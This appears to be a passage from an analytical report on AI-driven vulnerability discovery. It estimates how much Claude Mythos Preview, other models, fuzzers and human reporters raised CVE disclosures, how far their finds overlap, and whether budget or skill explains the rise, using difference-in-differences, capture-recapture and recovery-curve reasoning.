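where $N_{it}$ is the number of vulnerabilities in firm $i$'s products that became public in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ allows each firm its own usual level, $\delta_t$ allows for anything that affected all firms in that month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains. The coefficient $\beta$ then measures how much more disclosures grew at firms with access. Mosk estimates it at 0.784, a rise of about 120%, or about 36 extra disclosures per firm per month. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 229%. When Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect vanished, as it should.

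The rise does not seem to come from a backlog of old reports. The typical time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22 at the Glasswing firms, and the number of flaws that had waited longer than three months did not change.

The estimate is much smaller when the Glasswing firms are compared with other large firms outside China. Mosk used 26 such firms, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, and found a rise of about 40%, with a wide margin of error. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in April and May than later, so the shorter period probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates.

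Changes in disclosures varied a lot between organizations. Oracle was not a launch partner, yet its disclosures went from 28 a month before the launch to 67 in April and May and 719 from June to September. It may have been among the new members that joined in June, whom Anthropic did not name. The Linux Foundation had access from the start, and its disclosures rose from about 9 a month to 13, then fell back to between 9 and 10.

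#### The model released in February

Claude Opus 4.6 was available from February 2026 to anyone outside the barred countries, so it could also have raised the Glasswing firms' numbers relative to those of the Chinese firms. Mosk checked this by estimating a separate effect starting in February. This lowered the Mythos Preview coefficient from 0.784 to 0.486, which implies a relative increase of about 63%. The February coefficient was 0.452, which implies an increase of about 57%, so the two estimated effects were nearly equal.

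This split is less informative than it appears. The February effect covers only two months before the launch, and many launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in one of them, March. Part of the effect attributed to Opus 4.6 is therefore probably due to Mythos Preview. The split also depends on how the firms are weighted. In a version that uses raw counts, which give the largest vendors more influence, the Mythos effect is nearly a tripling and the February effect is about 20%, too small to distinguish from zero.

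Neither version measures spending. Glasswing firms got a better model, free credits and a strong reason to start looking, all within a few weeks. Mosk's estimate is for the combined effect of all three, and the February step also combines several effects if firms were spending more by then.

#### Finds by people without the model

Outside researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, so their results help to show what else was changing. The average Glasswing firm published 18 externally found vulnerabilities a month before it had access and 54 afterwards. Finds by the firms' own teams grew faster, from about 4 a month to 32, but they account for only about a third of the total rise. External finders account for about 42%, and the source of the rest is unknown. (The firms' own share rises to about 41% if one counts flaws that a vendor lists without crediting anybody.)

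Some of the external finders worked for other Glasswing firms and may have used Mythos Preview. But individuals with no listed employer also tripled their finds, from 11 a month per firm to 33. Most of the extra external reports came from people whom nobody had credited in 2024. They probably had help from public AI models, although the records rarely show this. The firms may also have used Mythos Preview to check outside reports faster, and so published more of them. Whatever the mix of causes, outsiders' finds nearly matched the contribution of a restricted model that Anthropic considered a leap, as one would expect if finding many of the flaws took only more searching.

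Other signs suggest that different searchers now find the same flaws. Lbath and colleagues note that three parties reported the same PHP vulnerability within six weeks in autumn 2026, and that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one vulnerability in 2024. Compared with researchers who had never worked on Glasswing firms' code, those who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Mythos Preview may have been finding bugs that people would otherwise have found, which would be good evidence that those bugs were within human reach.

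I don't put much weight on this, because the 57% comes from comparing groups of researchers. Total Glasswing finds involving someone with a credit from 2024 roughly doubled over the same period, so people had not run out of flaws to report. Mosk also warns that the decline may partly continue a drift that began in 2025. Researchers may have moved to code where they expected less competition.

### Which kinds of flaw increased

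If the new model had mainly gained speed, one might expect it to find more of the kinds of vulnerabilities that AI tools were already good at finding. Mosk tests this with a measure of AI exposure, which counts a vulnerability as exposed if it is a memory-safety flaw, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. AI systems find these flaws most easily because a crash or an automatic memory checker can confirm a guess with almost no effort. Memory-safety flaws made up 17% of all vulnerabilities in the data and 36% of those at Glasswing firms.

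Mosk also sorted the flaws in several other ways and estimated the rise for each kind. The categories overlap.

| Kind of vulnerability | Estimated rise relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| All | 120% |
| Memory-safety flaws (AI-exposed) | 90% |
| All other types | 115% |
| Flaws that an automatic test can confirm | 130% |
| Flaws that need an understanding of what the software is meant to do | 105% |
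| High impact | 150% |
| Open to remote attack without a password or the victim's help | 110% |
| Present in many releases | 80% |

The margins of error are wide, so the differences between rows mean little. The broadly similar rise across all rows is more informative. Missing permission checks and broken logins roughly doubled, so the surge was not confined to crashes that a machine could find by chance over many attempts. But those flaws did not rise faster than the others, as they should have if the model had mainly improved at understanding what programmers intended. Flaws present in many releases, which Mosk uses as a rough substitute for old ones, had the smallest estimated rise.

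A larger budget would produce an even rise if every kind of bug was still plentiful, but so would a model that had improved equally at finding every kind. The table is therefore stronger evidence against a narrow improvement in skill than against a general one.

Lbath and colleagues found a similar pattern in the public catalogue as a whole. The number of new entries rose in 2026 in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest organisations that issue CVE numbers. Records that vendors issued for their own software grew 2.8 times, while those from third parties such as researchers and reward programmes grew 1.6 times. Vendors had always been able to read their own code, so the faster growth suggests that many had not been searching it nearly as hard as they could.

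The new entries were also somewhat more serious. Issuers rated 56% of them high or critical between July and October 2026, up from 46% in 2025, and the increase remains when comparing the same issuers and types of flaw. Monthly reports of severe bugs at least ten years old rose to 6 to 11 times their earlier level, depending on the kind of software, mostly in line with the general rise in reports. Among bugs of known age, the share of old ones grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points, and outside the Linux kernel the age is known for just 2 to 3% of entries. A first thorough search could explain the increase.

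#### Severity and the choice of target

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares AI-found flaws with others from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws Google attributed to AI would let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk and 58% as medium, compared with 69% and 28% of the others.

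Google thinks this difference mostly reflects where people point the AI systems, rather than a difference in skill. Research programmes tend to aim them at important infrastructure and at the boundaries that protect sensitive privileges, where almost any flaw is serious. Only about 3% of each group was rated above medium risk, so AI-found flaws were less often trivial but no more likely to be among the most dangerous.

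A comparison by Lbath and colleagues supports Google's explanation. They compared records that name an AI system as the finder with other records from the same issuers, which removes much of the effect of choosing important targets. The share rated high or critical was about the same in both groups. The two analyses use different severity scales, and both rely on the minority of records that name an AI tool. Google adds that cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws without requesting a CVE number, so the visible cases may not be typical.

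Even a real difference in severity would be weak evidence of deep insight, because a flaw such as a missing password check can be disastrous yet obvious to anyone who opens the right file.

### Equal budgets on the same code

Researchers could separate skill from spending by giving an older model and a newer one the same budget to search the same code, then counting the confirmed vulnerabilities each finds per dollar. The closest existing benchmark Epoch AI could name was a private Anthropic test based on open-source projects, which also measures exploitation.

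Firefox would be a good place to try it, because its source code is public and old versions are still available. An evaluator could use the version from just before the first AI scan, which presumably contained all 293 flaws except any introduced later. Both models would need the same harness, the same files and several independent runs.

Suppose that Mythos Preview finds 200 real flaws for $100,000 and Opus 4.6 finds 60 for the same amount. That would show that the newer model is better value, but not whether the other 140 flaws required a better model or just more spending. To find out, we could keep increasing the budget for Opus 4.6. If it finds most of the 200 by the time it has spent $1 million, the newer model has made those flaws about ten times cheaper to find, and someone with a larger budget could have found them earlier with the older model. If Opus 4.6 levels off at 80 and further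 runs only repeat the same finds, about 120 of the flaws were out of its reach on any plausible budget.

The evaluator should report the number of runs and the amount of text the models processed, as well as the cost. Prices change for commercial reasons, and if the older model's price were cut, it would find more vulnerabilities per dollar without being more skilled. The total cost should include checking reports, since much of a newer model's advantage may be that it produces fewer false positives.

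Mozilla has published fixes for these flaws, so a model trained after April 2026 may have learned where some of them were. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both predate the fixes in Firefox 150, so they are better suited to this test than any newer model would be.

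## How far AI systems, fuzzers and human reporters find the same vulnerabilities

Google already runs a rough version of this comparison every day, though with a fuzzer in place of the older model and without equal budgets. Two automated searchers examine new code in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs and watches for failures when V8 runs them. Big Sleep uses a language model to read the code and look for flaws. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), written for Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, compares their results from April to September 2026.

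The number of bugs the two systems share matters, and so does whether their results are nested, meaning that one system finds nearly everything the other does and more.

### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on V8

The comparison is fair in that both systems look for bugs in newly added code, so Big Sleep gets no advantage from old flaws in neglected files. The effort is harder to compare. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually picks up a change within a few hours, while Big Sleep runs once a day and writes a test case for each bug it finds. Groß gives no cost per bug because nobody has tuned either system to keep that cost low.

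The lead changes hands twice as Groß narrows down the reports.

| What is counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep's early reports included many configuration problems, such as a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings that did not yet work properly. These bugs were real but had little effect on security, and excluding them puts Fuzzilli ahead of Big Sleep.

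Many of Fuzzilli's reports were repeats. ClusterFuzz, which files the reports for both systems, does not detect every duplicate. In one case it filed a Fuzzilli report on 11 May and closed it the same day because the test case no longer caused a crash. Developers had probably just fixed the same bug under another report.

Groß therefore counts a report as actionable only if nobody marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour, and at least one fix refers to it. About a fifth of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports pass this test, as do nearly half of Big Sleep's. Groß calls the resulting counts, 37 against 45, roughly a tie.

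The specific bugs the two systems reported overlapped by 25%. Groß warns that this comparison method tends to underestimate the overlap. Project Zero also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that the two approaches could, in theory, overlap by roughly 60%.

Bug reports could understate the overlap. If Fuzzilli reports a bug and a developer fixes it the same day, Big Sleep has no chance to find it. When both systems report the same bug and a developer marks one report as a duplicate, only the other counts as actionable, which can also hide the shared find.

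### What the overlap implies about the total

The Lincoln index needs the number of shared bugs, and a percentage gives that number only if we know what it is a percentage of. Suppose it is the share $J$ of all the distinct vulnerabilities found. Then the number found by both systems is

$$m = \frac{J\,(n_1+n_2)}{1+J} = \frac{0.25 \times 82}{1.25} \approx 16,$$

and the index gives $37 \times 45 / 16 \approx 104$ vulnerabilities. Applying the 60% figure to the same counts gives 31 shared bugs and a total of about 54. The table also shows the totals if the percentage is a share of one system's finds.

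| Overlap as a share of | Total if the overlap is 25% | Total if the overlap is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct vulnerabilities | 104 | 54 |
| Big Sleep's 45 | 151 | 62 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 185 | 76 |

This is a sensitivity test, not an estimate of how many flaws V8 contains. The 60% comes from a different set of bugs and a different kind of test, and both systems' counts depend on who reported first. But the number of missed vulnerabilities depends heavily on the overlap. In the first row, the two systems together have missed about 38 vulnerabilities at 25% overlap and only about three at 60%.

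The overlap also affects how close one tool's finds come to being a subset of the other's. If the tools shared 16 bugs, Fuzzilli found 21 that Big Sleep missed and Big Sleep found 29 that Fuzzilli missed, so they appear to find mostly different bugs. If they shared 31, Big Sleep found all but six of Fuzzilli's 37 bugs and 14 others, so Fuzzilli's finds are fairly close to a subset of Big Sleep's. Groß concludes that on either figure a substantial portion of the vulnerabilities were discoverable by only one of the two approaches, and recommends using both.

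### Why fuzzers miss what models find

Some flaws are hard for a fuzzer to find because few inputs trigger them. In a 2023 conference talk about Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith gave concurrency problems, such as race conditions, as an example of bugs that remain hard to find by fuzzing. Language models can sometimes work out an input that triggers such a flaw by reasoning. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a system that adds language-model agents to Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs. The combined system exploited 35 of the 46 benchmark vulnerabilities that Jazzer had missed.

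Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, but a person who knows the rules might notice one immediately.

This limits what we can conclude from Big Sleep's exclusive finds. The model found flaws that one very good fuzzer did not, but the comparison included no human reviewers. Some of these flaws may have been easy to find for anyone who read the new code that day.

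V8 also differs from most software because Google had fuzzed it intensively for years, and Fuzzilli is built specifically for JavaScript engines. On a program with only a generic fuzzer, the model would probably find a larger share of flaws that the fuzzer missed, without being any more capable.

### Three models on the same three projects

AI models can overlap even less in the vulnerabilities they find than Big Sleep and Fuzzilli did. In November 2026 the security company Echo had three models search the same two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, using the same harness and validation process. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

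According to Echo's press release, carried by IT Business Net as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), the three models produced 446 raw findings. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, explains that Echo then removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws in code that an attacker could not reach. That left 121 distinct potential issues, of which 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

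Echo sells a product that runs several models over the same code, so low overlap is good for its business. It hasn't named the three projects because their maintainers are still dealing with the reports, so outsiders can't yet check the list.

Taken at face value, the counts suggest that many flaws remain. Chao's lower bound, with three searches, gives

$$121 + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{100^2}{2\times 20} \approx 288.$$

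If half of the 100 single-model issues are false, only 71 issues remain and the bound drops to

$$71 + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{50^2}{2\times 20} \approx 113.$$

Echo's tests give some idea of the real error rate. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, reports that the models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, and that Echo tried to exploit all 55. It confirmed 31 as severe. Another 11 worked but did less damage than the model had predicted, and 13 did not work. If 13 in 55, or 24%, of the single-model issues were false, the bound would be about 193.

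Even this error rate is uncertain, because GLM-5.3, one of the three models under test, wrote the exploits used to check the findings of all three. A failed exploit may mean the flaw isn't real, or only that GLM-5.3 couldn't exploit it. Nobody tested the 66 milder issues this way.

Agreement between the models was not a reliable sign of a real flaw either. Eight of the raw findings came from all three models, and Echo's filtering removed seven of them. Some of the seven may have accurately described behaviour that the developers had documented, but the models can still make the same mistake about what counts as a vulnerability. Similarly, all of Snyk's model runs reported an SQL injection in a function that only prints its query.

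#### Why two models missed one bug

Smith describes one of the flaws that a single model found. A service that uses the JavaScript package to add files to an archive can be shut down by 512 bytes of bad input. The package treats such input as a minor problem almost everywhere, but in one place the error bypasses the application's error handling and ends the program.

Only Mythos found the flaw. Yuval Saggie, the Echo researcher whom Smith interviewed, said that GLM-5.3 had not looked at the relevant code, while GPT-5.6 Sol had read it while looking for another type of attack. GLM-5.3 therefore failed at localisation. Neither miss shows that the model couldn't have recognised the flaw if someone had pointed to it, and either model might have found it on another run.

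No single model found everything the others did, either. Mythos had the most validated findings, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best on one project, and GLM-5.3 found validated issues that both of the others missed. The GLM-5.3 search cost about $22 and the Mythos search $303, nearly 14 times as much.

*Beyond Fable*, a comparison of four models on two codebases by another security firm, SRLabs, reached a similar conclusion. Together, the models found much more than any one of them did alone, and adding even a much smaller model widened the coverage. SRLabs thinks the models have different strengths, with Claude best at reasoning about the design of a whole program, for instance, and GLM-5 best at tracing how data moves through it.

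### How much of the disagreement is chance

Echo ran each model only once per project, so its results can't tell us how often a model would have disagreed with itself.

The counts alone can be explained without assuming that any model is a specialist. Suppose the three projects contain 300 flaws, and each model has an independent 16% chance of finding any one of them. On average, about 102 flaws would be found by exactly one model, 19 by exactly two and one by all three. Echo's counts were 100, 20 and 1. The models could therefore be interchangeable, with each having found a small random sample of a large pool of flaws.

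If so, a second run of the same model should also repeat only about 16% of the first run's findings. That control is missing, and the closest substitute is Snyk's repeated runs, in which Tal and colleagues found that 85% of the matched reference findings recurred in all five runs, but only 14% of the extra reports did.

We can use the counts of those extra reports to work out the average result of three runs of one configuration, and compare it with the result from Echo's three models.

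| Issues found by | Echo: three different models | Snyk: three runs of one configuration, extra reports only |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 83% | 55% |
| Two searches | 17% | 22% |
| All three | 1% | 23% |

So results differ a good deal even when nothing changes between runs. Snyk's extra reports came from running the same model three times, yet more than half would have looked like one model's exclusive find if three different models had produced them. But this much chance variation doesn't explain why Echo's models almost never all agreed.

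Comparing two searches at a time gives the same impression. In Snyk's data, a second run repeated about 54% of the first run's extra reports, whereas in Echo's test a second model repeated only about 16% of the first model's issues. If Echo's models repeat themselves as often as Snyk's did, the overlap between models is about 0.3 times the overlap between runs of the same model, which suggests that the models have different strengths. In that case, Chao's formula can overestimate the total, as it did for the two specialists.

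The weak point in this argument is that Snyk's applications were tiny. A model could read all of the code on every run, while one of Echo's Java libraries had more than 80,000 lines. If each run covered a random 30% of such a library and repeated 54% of the earlier finds in that part, it would repeat about 16% of all the earlier finds. That matches the overlap Echo found, so incomplete coverage could explain the disagreement without any difference between the models. Echo could test this by running all three models again, which would cost about $355.

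How much a model's reports vary between runs also depends on how readily it reports a suspected flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting made five distinct extra reports, all of which appeared in more than one run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the same setting made 60, of which 37 appeared in a single run. The Sonnet configurations also found more of the reference flaws, about 81% compared with 68% for Opus 4.6. A model that reports weaker suspicions will therefore find more real flaws, but its reports will overlap less with those of other searchers and vary more between its own runs.

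Some differences between models are clearly not due to chance. Neither Opus 4.6 configuration ever reported the reference flaw involving cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site. The other three configurations found it every time. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a similar difference on an old OpenBSD bug, which Opus 4.6 reproduced in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed every time.

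A model can also miss the same flaws consistently. In Snyk's largest application, Opus 4.6 at its high setting got the same score in all five runs but missed every path traversal flaw on the reference list. (These let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.)

### Duplicate reports to real projects

Echo argues that an attacker and a defender who use different models may see entirely different weaknesses in the same program. Many maintainers of widely used software have the opposite impression, because they keep receiving reports of the same AI-found vulnerabilities from people who don't know each other.

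Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. By spring 2026 the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier, and most were correct. Tarreau also saw duplicate reports every day, which he said had "never happened before".

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports. The kernel's new documentation adds that several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* explains that reporters write to a private list and cannot see what others have sent. This makes duplication worse for maintainers but helps evaluators, because the second reporter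 can't have copied the first report from the list.

Some of these repeats are more informative than others. Torvalds said maintainers often have to reply that they fixed a bug a week or a month ago. Someone who reports a bug after the fix may have searched an old copy of the code or learned about the flaw from the fix.

Duplicates that arrive before a fix are better evidence. Maintainers usually handle a serious flaw under embargo, meaning everyone involved keeps it secret until a fix is ready. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion from spring 2026, Lang wrote that Red Hat was receiving duplicates during the embargo period from independent groups that use language models. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, replied that the same was happening with the kernel within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

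That is much faster than human rediscovery used to be. At the rates Atefi and colleagues measured for Chromium, an unfixed flaw had about a 3% chance of a second report in its first five days.

Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, gave the only number in the discussion, estimating that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were being reported more than once. This was an impression from memory, and he didn't state a period or count. He added that the invalid reports were each wrong in their own way. Similarly, the models in Snyk's test agreed on most of the flaws that the analyser confirmed and varied far more in their other reports.

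Alan Coopersmith of Oracle pointed to similar floods of reports at three projects that make software for looking up internet addresses. A reporter posting as ROI AI disagreed. They had sent a dozen issues to OpenStack, a system for running cloud data centres, and said that the maintainer in the discussion had not called any of them invalid or duplicate. If a third of OpenStack's flaws drew a second report, the chance that none of a dozen would do so is less than 1%. So the rate probably differs between projects, unless the maintainers received duplicates without mentioning them.

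### Many searchers on the same target

Low overlap in tests and frequent duplicates in practice can both be true because a test compares two or three searches, while a popular project may attract dozens. Suppose $K$ independent searchers each have a probability $p$ of finding a given flaw before somebody fixes it. Of the flaws that at least one of them finds, the share that more than one finds is

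$$1-\frac{Kp(1-p)^{K-1}}{1-(1-p)^K}.$$

With $p$ at 16%, as in Echo's test, the share rises quickly with the number of searchers.

| Searchers | Share of found flaws reported more than once |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 88% |

Five searchers whose finds overlapped as little as those of Echo's models would therefore produce roughly the duplicate rate that Bagnall describes. If each searcher had only a 2% chance of finding a given flaw, reaching that rate would take 38 searchers, and any two of them would share just 2% of their finds.

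The searchers who report flaws to these projects probably have more in common than Echo's models did. Torvalds blames the duplicates on people who use the same tools, and two runs of one model tend to share more finds than runs of two different models. Some flaws are also easier to find than others, so a few easy ones may account for most of the duplicates while many harder ones have none.

More searching could explain much of the rise in duplicates without any new ability. In Atefi and colleagues' data, 9.3% of the vulnerabilities in stable releases of Firefox had more than one finder. If all flaws were equally easy to find, four times as many searches would raise that share to about a third. Reports to the Linux security list rose more than tenfold in two years, but maintainers there fix flaws within days, which leaves less time for a second report.

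Duplicate reports also reveal only some independent discoveries. Jacob Bachmeyer pointed out in the mailing-list discussion that a second finder with bad intentions may use the flaw to attack people instead of reporting it. Bachmeyer concluded that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, because anyone who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Echo's results suggest this is too strong for any given pair of searchers, but the rule may be sensible for a program that hundreds of people are searching.

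Duplicate reports can help in judging a new model, depending on who sent them. If people using older public models keep reporting the same flaws as people using the new one, the new model wasn't needed to find them. If only people with the new model report a flaw, the model may have made it easier to find, although the older models might still find it with a larger budget. Maintainers could collect this evidence with fairly little effort by asking each reporter which model they used and when the search began. They could then compare duplicates within one model with duplicates between models, on real vulnerabilities and with far more searchers than Echo had.

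## Experiments that give known vulnerabilities to weaker or cheaper searchers

An experiment lets researchers choose the searcher, which they can't do when studying duplicate reports. They take code in which a strong model found a vulnerability, restore it to its state before the fix, and give it to a weaker or cheaper model. If that model also finds the vulnerability under the same conditions, the original discovery did not require the strong model's special ability.

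A failure is harder to interpret, because the weaker model may be unable to detect the flaw, or it may have had a poor harness, a small budget or an unlucky run.

It is also hard to keep the conditions the same, because the researchers already know where the flaw is and can easily give some of that away. A searcher has to reach the flawed code (localisation) and then recognise the flaw. Its catchability is therefore a product,

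$$p = \ell q,$$

where $\ell$ is the probability that a run examines the flawed code closely and $q$ is the probability that it then recognises the flaw. Suppose a searcher reads ten functions picked at random from a codebase of 10,000, and would recognise the flaw half the time. Its catchability is $0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.0005$. If the researchers hand it the right function, $\ell$ becomes 1 and the catchability jumps to 0.5. That is a thousandfold increase, and the searcher is no better than before.

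### Small models on isolated code

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE tested cheap models on two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, describes the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

Eight models each received the flawed FreeBSD function, with an explanation of its role and a note that one of the lengths it uses comes from the network. All eight found the flaw, a plain buffer overflow, in a single reply without any tools. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the units of text that models process).

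The OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it depends on how comparisons behave when very large numbers wrap around. Of the eight models, only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning, while Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

Fort concludes that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that the harness and the expertise built into it matter more than which model it runs. AISLE sells such a system and uses it with models from several companies, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The models described possible exploits but did not build any, so the tests have little bearing on Anthropic's claims about exploit development.

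The main objection is that AISLE had already located the relevant code. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* wrote that the phrase "isolated the relevant code" could be "doing a lot of heavy lifting". Fort makes a similar point in a list of caveats and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The prompts often included hints as well. For the OpenBSD flaw, AISLE told the models to consider wraparound, which is central to the bug.

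So the tests are evidence about $q$, and only when the models have help. For the FreeBSD flaw, $q$ was close to 1 even for very cheap models. For the OpenBSD flaw, most of the models failed even when given the right code and a strong hint, although each had only one attempt.

### Recognising that a flaw is gone

After AISLE published these results, Chase Brower gave the repaired FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest of the models, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six of the models three times each on both versions of the function. All 18 runs on the flawed version found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version also reported one. Three models were wrong about the repaired version every time, so repeating the run would not have corrected them. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right about both versions every time.

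An alarm from this group of models is therefore weak evidence. They flag the flawed version with probability 1 and the repaired version with probability of about two thirds, so an alarm multiplies the odds that the function is flawed by only 1.5. A repaired function is unusually hard to judge because it still contains the risky copying operation, so false alarms are presumably rarer in ordinary code.

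But even rare false alarms add up over a whole codebase. Suppose a model flags every flawed function and 5% of the sound ones. In a codebase with 10,000 functions and one flaw, it would produce about 500 false reports and one true one. At $500 of an engineer's time per report, as in the earlier example, checking them would cost about $250,000.

To localise a flaw, a cheap model can read every function instead of guessing where to look, but it then has to be right about nearly all the functions that have no flaw. AISLE supplied the function, which removed this problem as well. Fort replies that the harness has to catch the false alarms. That may well be possible, but then the harness and the model need to be tested together.

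### Tests that supply less

Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning products, tried conditions closer to Anthropic's. It ran open and frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in a coding agent and asked them to find vulnerabilities in the files that contained the two flaws. No model identified either flaw in any trial. The models still mostly failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

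Semgrep's result suggests that the explanations and hints in AISLE's prompts mattered a lot, since pointing to the function was not enough. But Opus 4.6 reproduced an old OpenBSD bug in all three of its runs in the comparison that The Decoder reported. Results this different probably mean that the prompt and the harness change $q$ by a large factor, so a single failed test is poor evidence that a model can't find a flaw.

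AISLE answered its critics with nano-analyzer, an open-source harness that scans a codebase without hand-picked snippets. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the harness found the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests with models as small as 3.6 billion parameters. AISLE did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher called clearbluejar ran the harness on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a rerun made the result less clear.

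The FreeBSD discovery therefore looks like the result of broad search, because cheap models could recognise the flaw and at least one cheap system could find it without being told which function to examine. The evidence that the OpenBSD discovery also came from broad search is much weaker.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, describes a broader test. It used nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found, all apparently too recent for the other models to have learned about in training. Each model got the name of the flawed file and access to the rest of the code, but no other hints. GPT-5.5 and at least one other model found four of the nine in a single run each. Several models could identify each of the nine when told exactly where to look and what to look for, so the hints made a large difference here too.

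Nine flaws and one run per model are too few for a precise estimate. Four out of nine is consistent with a true success rate on such flaws of anywhere from about 14% to 79%. Gemma 4 also found four, but it had extra attempts because its software kept crashing, and on one of those attempts it found a flaw that only Claude Opus had found until then.

Eddie Zhang's test with phpIPAM, a web program for managing network addresses, supports a similar conclusion. A local model that read the code file by file succeeded every time, while frontier models were inconsistent. Reading every file guarantees that the model reaches the flawed one, which may explain the difference. When a flaw is easy to recognise, reading every file can make up for using a weaker model.

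### HoF-Bench

AISLE's researchers ran a much larger experiment in July 2026. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, took 95 CVEs that AISLE's own system had found in eight open-source projects, including curl and OpenSSL. They gave ten small or inexpensive models the code from before the fixes. Each model tried every flaw four times with a generated briefing about the code and four times without one, which makes

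$$95 \times 10 \times 2 \times 4 = 7{,}600 \text{ runs}.$$

The models received the files containing each flaw, without a description of the flaw. The files for each flaw totaled a median of 911 lines, so the models still had to do some searching. A larger model then judged whether any finding matched the real flaw in its location, cause, conditions for attack and impact. The judge did not know which model had produced the finding.

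The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in four passes, and the weakest found 38 in its better setting. Four passes found 53% on average across all models and both settings, while a single pass found roughly 36%. The briefing made little difference to how many flaws the models found, but it increased the number of reports to check.

Mixing models helped slightly more than repeating the best one. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 from four passes of GPT-5.6 luna. The gain was clearer per dollar, as twelve passes shared among three cheaper models found 70 flaws for $66, while the four passes of GPT-5.6 luna cost $128. Together, the runs across all models and settings found 85 of the 95 flaws.

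So most of AISLE's finds did not need a frontier model once someone had supplied the right files. This result does not carry over directly to Mythos Preview's finds, because the list contains only flaws that AISLE's system had already caught, and the test used a simpler harness related to that system. The harness would probably do better on these flaws than on a list produced by someone else's model.

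The results also depended heavily on the kind of code. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of FreeBSD, OpenBSD and most other system software. Nine of the 11 flaws that no model found with the briefing were in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that a web application's flaw is usually visible in the supplied files, whereas a flaw in C often depends on what happens across many calls elsewhere in the program.

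The experiment did not measure false alarms in sound code, because every task contained a known flaw. The models produced about three or four distinct findings for each flaw they recovered, and nobody checked whether the others were real.

### Recovery curves

Repeated runs can help distinguish a searcher that needs more tries from one that almost never succeeds. By the catchability formula, a thousand independent runs have a 63% chance of at least one success if $p$ is 0.001. If $p$ is 0.00001, the chance is about 1%, and the searcher would need 100,000 runs to reach 63%. A single run would almost certainly fail in both cases, so an evaluator who tries each flaw once cannot tell the two searchers apart.

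If the test set contains many flaws, the evaluator can plot the number recovered against the number of runs. The table shows two invented searchers that both find an average of 10 flaws out of 100 in one run. The first has a 10% chance of finding each flaw on each run. The second has a 50% chance of finding each of 20 flaws on each run and no chance of finding the other 80.

| Runs | Found by the searcher that needs more tries | Found by the searcher that is blind to 80 flaws |
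|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 34 | 19 |
| 16 | 81 | 20 |
| 64 | More than 99 | 20 |

As in the Firefox test proposed earlier, a curve that keeps rising suggests a larger budget could replace the stronger model, and one that flattens early suggests it could not.

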